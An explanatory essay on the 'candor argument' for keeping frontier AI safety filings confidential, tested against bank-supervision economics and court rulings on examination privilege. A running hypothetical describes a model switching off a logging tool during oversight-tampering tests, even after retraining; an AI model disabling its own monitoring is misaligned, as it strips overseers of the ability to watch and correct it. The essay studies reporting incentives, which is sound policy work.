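# The candor argument for confidential AI filings, tested against bank supervision, drug regulation and nuclear licensing

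## What is the candor argument for confidential AI filings?

The candor argument is that firms report more fully and honestly to a regulator when the public cannot read their reports. In artificial intelligence, it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These companies test their own systems and usually learn of failures first. Governments have begun to require them to report some of what they learn, and lawmakers have had to decide who may read the reports. Supporters of confidentiality expect a developer to admit more if no journalist, investor or plaintiff will see the admission. Opponents point out that confidentiality also lets a regulator ignore bad news without the public knowing.

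Bank supervisors, drug regulators and nuclear regulators have taken reports in confidence for decades. Their experience bears on whether secrecy made firms more candid and whether it made regulators more lenient or easier for industry to influence, though it could have done both.

### The filings at issue

A good deal of what developers disclose is already public. The main public document is the system card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, risks and test results at release. A confidential filing goes to a regulator instead, and a law or an agreement shields it from public release. The AI filings that the candor argument concerns are these:

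- Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models.
- Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.
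- Illinois's SB 315 puts the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of a similar regime, which starts on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI send reports on their riskiest models to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models.
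- Some developers share early model access or test findings with government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, under voluntary agreements.

The U.S. Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a record from a federal agency, and the agency must release it unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. FOIA does not cover state agencies, which have their own public-records laws, so a state that wants to keep AI filings secret has to write an exemption into state law. That exemption would let the agency refuse public-records requests, but it would not by itself stop a litigant from demanding the developer's own copy in court, or prevent leaks or hacking.

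### The chain of premises

Laid out step by step, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. The developer holds information that would damage it, such as a failed test or a near miss, and the regulator does not already have it.
2. The developer hesitates to write this down because it fears audiences other than the regulator: litigants, investors, rivals, the press, attackers.
3. Confidentiality removes that fear, or most of it.
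4. The developer therefore files a franker report.
5. The regulator acts on the franker report at least as well as an informed public would have made it act.

Developers hold damaging information, but they can also choose not to create it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A promise of confidentiality cannot reveal the results of tests that were never run, but it may remove one reason for not running them.

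Some indirect evidence suggests that firms fear outside audiences. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which US public companies use to tell investors about significant events. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. Firms that fear investors' reactions would write this way, but so would firms with little bad news to report. The sample also covers any company that discusses AI, and most of these do not train frontier models. The candor argument depends on whether the same firms would have told a regulator more in private, which the count does not show.

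Whether secrecy removes the fear depends on whom the developer fears. A confidential channel gives some protection to a company that worries mainly about lawsuits, and more if courts respect the confidentiality. It doesn't help a company that worries mainly about the regulator, which might delay its next release, because the regulator still reads the filing.

Removing the developer's fear does not by itself make it frank, because it still needs a reason to reveal what it knows. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to catch false statements. If a system card exaggerates a safeguard, independent researchers can test the released model and publish what they find, but they cannot correct a filing they have never seen. Secrecy therefore makes both honesty and dishonesty less risky for the developer, and it takes a formal model to work out when the developer should be more honest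 as a result.

The final step in the argument is that regulators oversee firms better with a fuller report that only a few officials read than with a thinner one that everybody can read. One danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees at the public's expense. Lack of capacity may be just as common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, says that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify technological harms, especially where government resources are limited. It concludes that policy should often put public-facing transparency first. If this is right, a perfectly candid filing could still lead to worse oversight than a mediocre public one because nobody at the agency had the time or expertise to act on it.

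### Confidentiality, immunity and compulsion

People in this debate confuse three legal tools. Confidentiality is a promise not to publish a report, and immunity is a promise not to punish the firm for what the report reveals. Compulsion is a duty to file, whereas a firm can decline to make a voluntary submission.

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing a model. In a test of whether the model would tamper with oversight, it switched off a logging tool in six of 200 runs. Engineers retrained it, and it did so once in the next 200 runs. The head of safety drafts two versions of a report to the regulator, both of them true. The long version gives both counts and states that nobody knows why the model still switched off the tool after retraining. The short version states that testing identified an issue with oversight tools and that the company has taken steps to address it.

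Confidentiality encourages the company to file the long version to the extent that it was worried about outside readers. Plaintiffs' lawyers won't find the report through a records request, and rivals' sales teams won't quote it. But the regulator will still read that the model tampered with its own monitoring, and may ask for a delay. If the company mainly fears a delay, it will still be tempted to file the short version.

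Immunity without confidentiality protects the company from fines but not from publicity. The regulator has promised not to fine it over the six runs, but the report will appear on a public website, where investors will read it. If the company worries more about bad press than about fines, it will still send the short version.

Requiring developers to file guarantees that the government receives something, but does much less to determine what the filing contains. A developer can meet a duty to send a summary by sending the short version, and a duty to report incidents depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The six runs would not qualify, so a developer that reported them as an incident would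 be doing so voluntarily.

Candor also matters when reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse events, such as reactions to vaccines, and suggest pairing such duties with safe harbors (legal protection for those who report) or other incentives. Firms that would stop sharing information under a voluntary scheme may keep filing under a mandatory one but disclose very little.

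The distinction also matters for interpreting the historical record, because regulators often use these tools together. Aviation, a common example in AI policy, combines confidential reporting with limited immunity from enforcement, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. If pilots and airlines report freely under both protections, we can't credit their frankness to confidentiality alone. They might have reported just as much if they had immunity but their names were public.

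### Who makes the argument, and on what grounds

Candor is only one reason for keeping a filing from the public, and in AI it is seldom the stated one. A filing may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and early publication may cause panic or hinder an emergency response. These reasons would justify secrecy even for a developer that would be just as honest in a public filing.

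The arguments for confidentiality can be separated by what each would cover. Trade secrecy covers a training method, and security covers a working technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Neither covers the fact that a model tampered with a logging tool in six of 200 runs, because that would teach a competitor or an attacker almost nothing. It would embarrass the developer a great deal, though, and only the candor argument would keep it from the public. By this test, most of the published case for confidential AI reporting rests on arguments other than candor.

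Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose "differential disclosure". Developers would give information about how they build and deploy models, including architecture, data and computing resources, only to government. They would share information about risks, harms and safeguards with government, other participating developers and independent experts. Kolt and colleagues justify the tighter restriction as a way to protect intellectual property. The arrangement is close to the reverse of what a pure candor argument would recommend, since embarrassing material, such as near misses and dangerous capabilities, would go to a wider group than commercial detail.

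Kolt and colleagues do take the other fears seriously and share much of the candor argument's diagnosis, but they don't rely on secrecy from the public to address them. For damage to reputation, they propose anonymized reports that would identify the developer to a sufficiently secure government body but not to rivals or experts. They propose liability safe harbors for legal exposure and legal sanctions for false reporting.

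The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from tests of biological risk into three tiers. High-level findings and study limitations go to the public. Detailed results and full threat models go to trusted networks, which can include government agencies. Specific vulnerabilities and training data stay with the developer and the few others who need them. The paper's main reasons for restricting access are information hazards (facts that would help someone do harm) and attention hazards (publicity that would draw malicious people to an idea), and it does not argue that confidentiality makes developers more candid.

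In that scheme, the tier often depends on the test result. If a test indicates that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk and withhold most of the potentially harmful detail. This seems sensible for security, but it also means that the public learns least about the worst results, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is withholding details out of caution or to avoid embarrassment.

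The second document, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), comes closest to the candor argument. The Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and describes the legal and technical arrangements it built for "candid exchange" among its members. But this case is for voluntary sharing, which the Forum separates from mandatory incident reporting to an authority. The Forum also lists the regulator's own penalties among the things firms fear, and advises against sharing arrangements that would trigger a duty to report, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". This works against the argument for confidential filings. If firms hold back because the regulator might act, keeping their filings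 from the public will not make them more candid. The Forum's reasoning instead supports immunity, or sharing that excludes the regulator. The Forum reports that a year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms, but does not describe any of them.

Governments have given similar reasons. In SB 53, the California Legislature justified secrecy by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which developers agreed to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They agreed to give more detail to trusted actors such as their home governments.

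The candor argument appears most plainly among people who want to supervise AI developers the way governments supervise banks. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents the promise of confidentiality as one of the most important ways supervisors secure cooperation. The same passage concedes that supervisors' wide discretion, much of it exercised in secret, makes regulatory capture more likely. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, argues instead that companies have a reason to be forthcoming because they know it can earn them lighter oversight. That incentive would exist even if every filing were public.

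Others doubt that developers will be honest by default. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, argue that firms may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" information about AI risks. Drawing on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, they sort the harmful practices into four kinds: steering what research gets done, controlling who sees it, shaping how far people trust it, and avoiding any acknowledgment of the risk. Keeping filings confidential could reduce the second practice at most. A firm that steers its research away from bad results, for example, has nothing damaging to put in a confidential report.

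Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include limiting confidentiality protections, but also expanding legal privileges and changing the rules on liability and immunity, so they do not simply take the opposite view to the candor argument. This mix of options seems right, because some protections may encourage firms to share information while others help firms hide it, and telling them apart is largely an empirical matter.

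### What would count as evidence

Bad news that a firm volunteered, that it reported early, and that somebody later confirmed is better evidence of candor than the number or length of its confidential filings. A firm can file often and admit nothing, and a private report may be longer than the public one because it contains trade secrets. "Volunteered" means that neither the form nor an earlier inspection had already forced the firm to disclose the news. "Early" means in time to affect a decision, and before a leak or an accident would have revealed the problem anyway. Confirmation has to come from outside the report, for instance from an inspector who checks the test logs and finds six bad runs, as the developer reported. To tell whether confidentiality produced the candor, one would also want to know what similar firms reported when the public could read the result.

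Capture is harder to identify, because leniency can be deliberate and sensible. Regulators practice forbearance when they delay or soften action that their own findings would justify. If a developer discloses a fault and the regulator gives it a month to fix it without a fine, that may be the bargain Wills has in mind. It is a stronger sign of capture when the regulator has documented a problem, the firm does not fix it, and the regulator neither forces the firm to act nor warns anyone the problem could hurt.

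Secrecy distorts the evidence on both counts. When a firm privately reports a problem and the regulator gets it fixed, outsiders may never hear of it. When a bank fails or a drug injures people, investigators open the files and the public learns what the regulator knew. Public cases therefore tend to make confidential oversight look worse than it is. The regulator's own files make it look better than it is, because a firm that successfully hid a problem looks the same in them as a firm that had none.

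## When would secrecy make a filer more honest?

Most of the formal work on this question concerns banks, because bank supervisors collect a great deal of information that investors would like to see. *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008) argues that publishing this information makes it harder to collect. Prescott was then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, which supervises banks and keeps its findings secret, so the conclusion was convenient for the institution, though not necessarily wrong.

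Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* how publishing what a supervisor learns can make banks less candid. A bank that reports a problem has to deal with the supervisor's response and, if the supervisor publishes the information, the market's response as well. A healthy bank has little to fear from either, so publication mainly discourages candor at troubled banks, where the supervisor most needs it. The supervisor must then accept worse information or spend more on examinations, though with enough examiners it could publish everything and still learn the truth.

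Letting banks choose whether to publish their ratings doesn't avoid the problem. US supervisors rate each bank from one (best) to five (worst). Suppose banks could reveal their ratings but not fake them. Banks with a one would publish at once. Investors would infer that every silent bank had a two or worse, so banks with a two would publish to avoid being mistaken for banks with worse ratings, and so on down the scale. Only the weakest banks would stay silent, and investors could infer their ratings from that silence. Prescott concludes that voluntary disclosure is effectively the same as mandatory disclosure, and that this justifies the rules forbidding banks to release their own ratings.

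This is stricter than the secrecy people usually propose for filings, because it binds the firm as well as the agency. If an AI developer could advertise a clean verdict from its regulator, the same unraveling would start.

Prescott and Slivinski make an exception for the 2009 stress test, in which supervisors estimated whether the 19 largest US banks could survive a deeper recession. The government ran that test to reassure investors, which required publishing the results. The value of secrecy therefore depends partly on what the information is for.

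### The price of a confession

In Prescott's model, outsiders don't see what the supervisor does with the information. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, changed that assumption. When a supervisor orders a bank to raise capital or stop paying dividends, investors usually find out and draw conclusions about the bank, even if they never see its report.

Capital here means money from shareholders, who lose it before the bank's creditors lose anything. In Berlin's model, the owners of a strong bank will manage it carefully without putting in extra capital, while the owners of a weak bank will be careful only if they have enough of their own money at stake. Capital is expensive, so ideally only weak banks would raise more of it, but their owners would rather pass them off as strong and avoid the expense.

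The confidential version of the model then runs as follows:

1. The bank learns whether it is strong or weak. The supervisor doesn't know.
2. The bank reports its type to the supervisor in confidence.
3. If the bank reports that it is weak, the supervisor believes it. If it reports that it is strong, the supervisor investigates, and discovers the truth with probability m. Otherwise the supervisor learns nothing.
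4. The supervisor decides whether the bank must raise capital. Creditors see this decision but not the report.

The supervisor commits to a policy in advance. It lets a bank operate without extra capital with probability p_l if the bank reports itself weak, and with probability p_h if the bank reports itself strong and has not been caught lying. Berlin also limits the punishment for lying, so the supervisor can at most make the bank raise the capital it should have had anyway.

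A weak bank now compares its chances of avoiding the expense. If it confesses, it avoids raising capital with probability p_l. If it lies, the supervisor misses the lie with probability 1 − m and then lets the bank off with probability p_h, so its overall chance is (1 − m)p_h. It will tell the truth only if confessing is at least as good a bet:

p_l ≥ (1 − m)p_h

Suppose the supervisor never demands extra capital from a bank that it believes to be strong, so p_h = 1. If it catches 60% of lies (m = 0.6), it must let off at least 40% of the banks that admit weakness. If it catches 90%, it has to let off only 10%. A supervisor that caught no lies would have to let off every bank that admitted weakness, which would make the admissions useless.

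So the regulator has to be lenient if it wants banks to be candid. Berlin stresses that a regulator with the public's interests at heart would choose this leniency in advance, even though it would prefer to act once it had the confession. The leniency need not come from capture, political pressure or a wish to hide past mistakes. Outsiders can't tell such a bargain from capture, though, because in both cases they see a weak bank that nobody has ordered to do anything.

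The same number of weak banks go uncorrected whether they all lie or all confess. Take 100 weak banks and m = 0.6. If all of them lied, the supervisor would catch 60, make them raise capital and miss the other 40. If all of them confess, it makes 60 raise capital and deliberately lets off 40. Confession saves the supervisor the cost of investigating and tells it which 40 are still weak, but Berlin's model gives it no further use for that knowledge. A real supervisor could watch those banks closely, though if they dislike close scrutiny, the prospect of it would make them less willing to confess.

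Creditors understand the bargain too. If we add 100 strong banks to the example, 140 banks operate without a capital order, and 40 of them are weak. Creditors can't tell which are weak, so they charge all 140 for the risk. At m = 0.9, only ten of 110 such banks are weak, so the surcharge is smaller. Strong banks therefore pay part of the cost of getting weak banks to be candid.

If the supervisor commits to publishing everything, no weak bank confesses, because confessing would guarantee both a capital order and a public announcement. Every bank claims to be strong, so the supervisor has to investigate them all. When an investigation turns up nothing, the supervisor orders the bank to raise capital just in case. At m = 0.6, all 100 weak banks hold enough capital, but 40 strong banks raise capital they don't need. Confidentiality instead leaves 40 weak banks with too little capital, but the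 supervisor spends less on investigations.

Berlin's main result weighs these costs. Let F be the expected loss from letting weak banks run without enough capital, E the expected cost of the capital that a supervisor demands when it can't tell who is weak, and C the cost of investigating weak banks, which confessions would save. Disclosure is better when

(1 − m)(F − E) ≥ C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that F exceeds E by 10 and C is 2. At m = 0.6, disclosure gains 4 and loses 2, so the supervisor should publish the reports. At m = 0.9, it gains 1 and loses 2, so the supervisor should keep them secret. The two policies are equally good at m = 0.8. Berlin assumes that F is larger than E. If unnecessary capital did more harm than careless weak banks, secrecy would always be the better policy.

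Disclosure therefore does better when the supervisor's own model is poor. A regulator that can't find things out for itself has little to threaten a liar with, so it has to offer the largest reward for each confession, even though it seems to need candor most. Berlin finds that below some critical value of m, the required reward is so large that a confidential regulator should give up on confessions and demand capital from every bank.

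For the developer that found its model tampering with a logging tool, forbearance would mean being allowed to release the model on schedule. A regulator that could not run its own tests on the model would have to allow this nearly every time to get the long version of the report. Unlike Berlin's banks, a developer learns its own condition only if it runs the tests.

### Raising the penalty for lying

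Berlin's result depends on weak punishments, and Berlin says so. Let G be what a weak bank saves by avoiding extra capital, and suppose the supervisor can also fine a liar an amount L. If honest weak banks must always raise capital and banks that pass for strong never do, a weak bank will confess when

L ≥ G(1 − m)/m

At m = 0.6, a fine of two-thirds of G is enough, and the supervisor no longer has to let anyone off. The required fine falls to a ninth of G at m = 0.9 and rises to nine times G at m = 0.1, which might bankrupt the firm. Marshall and Prescott's *State-contingent bank regulation with unobserved actions and unobserved characteristics* reached a compatible result in a different model. Capital rules alone did little to get banks of different quality to sort themselves, and adding fines made this much easier.

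Berlin concludes that if regulators could impose very large punishments, secrecy would always be best, because it would let them get the truth with almost no effort. The financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt reach the opposite conclusion in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings*. They point out that even in Prescott's model, banks try to fool their supervisors in private, so supervisors need penalties whether or not they publish. They also object that Prescott ignores any benefit of publication. If investors can use the information to discipline banks, Mehran and Spatt argue, the solution is to publish it and raise the penalties for untruthful or incomplete reports.

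One argument for disclosure is that outsiders may notice what supervisors miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) suggests that earlier disclosure about Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, might have let outsiders raise the alarm. Outsiders in Berlin's model can't do this because they have no way to investigate a bank. They can only adjust what they charge it.

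The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much larger fines would have to be under Mehran and Spatt's proposal. If the market's reaction to publication costs a weak bank a further D, whether it confesses or the supervisor catches it, the fine must be at least (G + D)(1 − m)/m. If that reaction costs as much as raising the capital, the necessary fine doubles. At m = 0.6 it rises from two-thirds of G to four-thirds, which seems manageable. At m = 0.1 it rises from nine times G to 18 times, which few regulators would impose. Berlin doubts that a regulator concerned with the public good would impose hugely wasteful penalties, and firms that share this doubt won't be deterred by the threat of them.

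A heavier penalty can also make filers less candid if it punishes them for disclosing their doubts. ProMarket's *fear of punishment distorts bank financial reporting* (2022) describes a bank that approached the Federal Reserve Bank of New York around 2015 about a trade its staff had doubts about. The New York Fed cleared the trade, but the Federal Reserve Board in Washington reviewed it and ruled it illegal. The story comes from unnamed observers, and it is unclear whether the bank paid a fine. Still, a bank that had volunteered a question and received that answer might well not ask the next time it had doubts.

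Regulators should set the penalty for a fault separately from the penalty for hiding it. A firm has reason to report itself only if it expects a smaller penalty for reporting than for staying silent. If confessing brings a fine of 10 and the regulator finds 60% of hidden faults, the fine for a hidden fault must exceed about 16.7. ProMarket proposes a scale of this kind, with a reward for very early reports, some punishment for late ones and a much larger punishment when the regulator finds the problem itself.

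Even a good scale applies to the firm as a whole, but the person who knows about the fault may be a trader or an engineer who expects to lose their job over it. If nobody tells management about the fault, management can't disclose it. ProMarket notes that a large bank may have around 250,000 employees, and that managers sometimes dismiss staff to show regulators that they are cooperating.

### When the public makes the speaker honest

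In the models so far, a public audience discourages honesty. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can also encourage it. "Cheap talk" means claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can verify. In the paper's model, a speaker knows which of two situations is real and makes a claim about it to two listeners, who then act on what they believe. The speaker may address each listener privately or both at once.

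The same reasoning applies to a firm that either has a serious problem or doesn't. In each situation, the firm gains or loses something when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. If the gain from one audience is negative in either situation, the firm would lie to that audience in that situation, so a sensible listener would ignore whatever it said in private. In public, the firm must tell both audiences the same thing, so only the sum of the two gains matters. The firm can speak credibly in public when that sum is at least zero in both situations.

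The numbers below are invented to illustrate the cases. In each pair, the first number is for a firm with a problem and the second is for a firm without one.

| Case | Gain with regulator | Gain with public | Sum | Credible to regulator in private? | Credible in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 3, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Subversion | 3, 2 | −5, 4 | −2, 6 | Yes | No |
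| One-sided discipline, by the regulator | 3, 2 | −1, 4 | 2, 6 | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline, by the public | −2, 4 | 3, 2 | 1, 6 | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | −2, 4 | 3, −1 | 1, 3 | No | Yes |
| No communication | −3, 4 | −5, 4 | −8, 8 | No | No |

The candor argument describes subversion, the only case in which secrecy makes the firm more honest with its regulator. The firm must be willing to tell the regulator the truth in private, and the public's reaction must be bad enough to stop it from doing so openly. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the candidate will read them.

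Secrecy does harm when a public audience gives the firm a reason to be honest. A developer might want to hide a fault from a regulator that could delay its release, but want its business customers to know, because they could work around the fault and spare the developer an expensive accident. If it has to make one statement to everybody, its wish to inform customers keeps it honest with the regulator.

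In mutual discipline, the firm would lie to either audience alone. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a company that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and a union to think it is not. Neither would believe it in private, but a public statement can be credible to both because overstating profits would help the company with the bond-raters and hurt it with the union.

Farrell and Gibbons also prove that if the speaker would be honest with each audience separately, it will be honest with both together. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, extended the model to three types of speaker and found cases where private talk conveys information but public talk can't be credible. This may matter in practice, because real firms have problems of many sizes. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) finds, in a more general model, that a speaker can sometimes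 convey more by combining public and private messages than by using either alone. A system card with a confidential annex would be such a combination.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students, who played as senders and receivers for small sums of money. In the mutual discipline game, senders told the truth 94% of the time in public, compared with 43% and 63% when they faced each receiver alone. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell from 97% in private to 80% in public. The theory predicted a fall to 50%, which would have made the messages uninformative.

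Publicity reduced receivers' trust much more than it reduced senders' honesty. In the subversion game, the receiver whose interests matched the sender's acted on 97% of private messages but only 22% of public ones, even though four in five of the public messages were true. The players were students with no reputation to lose, playing for at most about $33 including a show-up fee, so the percentages are poor estimates of how firms would behave.

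### What secrecy does to the regulator

Confidentiality also hides the regulator's work. Goldstein and Sapra argue in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (2013) that publication disciplines supervisors as well as banks. A commitment to publish eases depositors' fear that regulators might "privately forbear" by concealing bad news. This benefit would exist even if investors learned nothing new about the banks, because outsiders could still judge how demanding the test was and what the supervisor did about the banks that failed it.

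Goldstein and Sapra suggest that the 2009 US stress test succeeded largely because supervisors had to state in advance what a bank needed to pass, what a failing bank would have to do and what steps they would take themselves. The first European tests, in 2010, lacked the same credibility.

Goldstein and Sapra favor disclosing stress test results overall, but they describe several drawbacks. One bears directly on honest reporting, because bank managers who expect detailed publication may make short-sighted decisions to pass. Publication can therefore affect a firm's conduct as well as its candor. Goldstein and Sapra give little weight to the complaint that disclosure helps competitors, since one firm's loss is largely another's gain.

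*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) gives a reason to hide some of an official's work. Prat studies experts who want to look competent, and distinguishes between seeing what an expert decided and seeing how the decision turned out. In a version of Prat's numerical example adapted to bank examiners, half of all banks have a hidden fault and half of all examiners are good. A good examiner always recognizes a fault but can only guess when there is none, while a bad examiner always guesses.

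Examiners who follow their own judgment are right five times in eight. But suppose the public sees each verdict and later learns the truth. An examiner who cleared a faulty bank must be a bad one, because a good examiner would have spotted the fault. An examiner who alleged a fault still has a two-in-three chance of being good if the fault was real, and an even chance if it wasn't. Alleging a fault is always at least as good for an examiner's reputation as clearing the bank, so examiners stop following their judgment and give every bank the same verdict, which is right only half the time. If the public saw only whether each examiner had been right, examiners would go back to using their judgment.

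Prat connects this to the US Supreme Court's reasoning about officials' candor in the Watergate case, where the Court warned that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances".

Prat's result supports secrecy about decisions only if the public can see their consequences. If the public sees neither, concern for reputation gives an examiner no reason to get the answer right. Prat also finds that the more likely people are to see the consequences, the safer it is to let them see the decisions too. This favors publishing decisions once people can judge the results. Sweden, for example, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it.

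In a footnote, Prescott and Slivinski similarly suggest auditing supervisors after a bank fails. They also mention a 1991 law that requires supervisors to take certain actions, some of them public, when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Such a rule limits private leniency, but by Berlin's reasoning it also limits what a supervisor can offer in return for a confession. Mehran and Spatt report that examiners often delay downgrading a bank for fear of being wrong. An audit after the bank failed would reveal that delay too late to help the bank.

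### Conditions to test

The models suggest four things to check in any confidential reporting scheme:

- **Detection:** The regulator has a good chance of discovering a lie without the firm's help. Otherwise it must buy candor with a great deal of leniency.
- **Penalties:** Hiding a problem costs the firm clearly more than reporting it, after allowing for the chance that the regulator never finds out.
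- **Hostile outside audiences:** The firm would tell the regulator the truth in private, and it fears the public's reaction enough to stop it from doing so in public.
- **Visible regulatory action:** Outsiders can see what the regulator does, and can eventually compare it with what the regulator knew. This guards against private leniency, but it also weakens the promise of secrecy, because a delayed release or a capital order tells the public that something is wrong.

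## Has secrecy made banks franker with their examiners?

American bank regulators have kept their examination reports secret for generations, and federal courts protect that secrecy largely because they believe it makes banks more candid. The courts may be right, but most of the evidence is the word of regulators and bankers, who have other reasons to like secrecy, and the most relevant studies measure something other than candor.

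### What examiners can find without help

Three federal agencies examine US commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that don't. State agencies examine state-chartered banks as well.

A full on-site examination generally takes place every 12 to 18 months, according to the OCC's *Examinations*, and concentrates on the competence of the managers, the quality of the loans and compliance with regulations. *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (I)*, from the legal blog Presnell on Privileges, describes examiners visiting the bank, interviewing managers and staff, and reviewing its finances, policies and internal controls. They discuss their findings with management, often at length,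 then issue a report with conclusions and recommendations. They also rate the bank from one to five.

Examiners don't have to rely on the bank's goodwill. *From Confidential Supervision to Market Discipline* (Mathewson, 1986) explains that they can see whatever records they ask for, and that if a bank won't cooperate, they can question its staff under oath and issue subpoenas. Federal Reserve guidance for examiners also states that the Board can subpoena a document that a banker refuses to provide. But examiners don't verify individual transactions as auditors do, or follow a paper trail outside the bank.

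A bank can't easily refuse to hand over its loan files, so candor mainly adds what its staff could otherwise hold back. A loan officer can keep quiet about a borrower who seems to be in trouble, and a manager can wait to see whether examiners ask for an important file.

The agencies call the records this supervision produces "confidential supervisory information" (CSI), which includes examination reports, ratings and correspondence between a bank and its supervisor. Banks' quarterly balance sheets are public, and so are most final enforcement orders. Whether a bank's own business records count as CSI can depend on who holds the copy. Under the OCC's (2026) proposal to rewrite its disclosure rules, for example, a business plan would be CSI in the OCC's files but an ordinary company document on the bank's own computer. A litigant who can't get the OCC's copy could still demand the original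 from the bank. Secrecy therefore protects what bankers and examiners tell each other more than it protects the underlying facts.

### The legal protection

FOIA's eighth exemption lets agencies withhold anything "contained in or related to" reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution. It covers the whole examination process, and a requester can't overcome it by showing a good reason to see the records. Like any FOIA exemption, though, it doesn't stop a shareholder who sues the bank from subpoenaing the records.

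The agencies have tried to block that route by regulation. OCC rules declare the agency's non-public information to be its property and, with some exceptions, forbid banks to release it without permission. In a 1997 letter, the OCC told a judge that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to hand over 12 years of examination reports, even for the judge's private inspection, and maintained that the privilege protecting the reports belonged to the OCC. But an agency can't create a privilege just by announcing one, because that takes a legislature or a court, as Presnell on Privileges points out.

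The most influential court to do so was the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in a case about Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company. Shareholders alleged that in 1989 and 1990 its officers had inflated the stock price with falsely optimistic statements about bad loans. They wanted the examination reports because these would show what Fleet knew at the time. Fleet, the OCC and the Federal Reserve all refused to produce them. A lower court then ordered the agencies to hand over everything they had given to Fleet, reasoning that they had already shared it. It also ordered them to hand over the factual parts of examiners' interview notes.

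*Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992), an appeals court opinion by Ginsburg, rejected the theory that agencies weaken the privilege by giving a bank its own report. The court reasoned that sharing the report is part of supervision, and that if sharing weakened the privilege, the privilege would soon become "a dead letter" (quoted in Dorsey's *The Bank Examination Privilege*). It sent the dispute over the reports back to the lower court to weigh the agencies' interest in secrecy against the shareholders' need for the reports.

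The bank examination privilege that emerged from this and later cases shields examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but a litigant can overcome it by showing good cause. It doesn't shield purely factual material. In the Fleet case, the court upheld the order to produce the factual parts of the notes, which recorded what Fleet's employees and directors had told the examiners.

The bank examination privilege is supposed to encourage banks to admit problems, but it protects opinions better than facts. An examiner's opinion that a bank's lending is reckless therefore gets more protection than a banker's admission that a borrower has stopped paying. The privilege may encourage frankness more in examiners than in bankers, although a 1995 appeals court decision extended it to a bank's responses to examiners' opinions.

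One federal statute deals more directly with what banks hand over. It lets a bank show examiners confidential advice from its lawyers and keep its attorney-client privilege against everyone else. The bank no longer has to choose between informing its supervisor and protecting itself in court. But the statute preserves only existing privileges, so it doesn't protect an embarrassing document that no lawyer wrote.

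### What evidence did the court have?

The opinion held that successful supervision depends on the "quality of communication" between bank and regulator, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Does Your Outside Counsel Firm Understand Bank Examination Privilege*. It also said bank managers must be "open and forthcoming" with examiners. A New York court went further in 2013 and called "absolute candor" essential. These claims about how people behave are plausible, but they come from reasoning about the nature of supervision, not from any comparison of what banks disclosed with and without secrecy.

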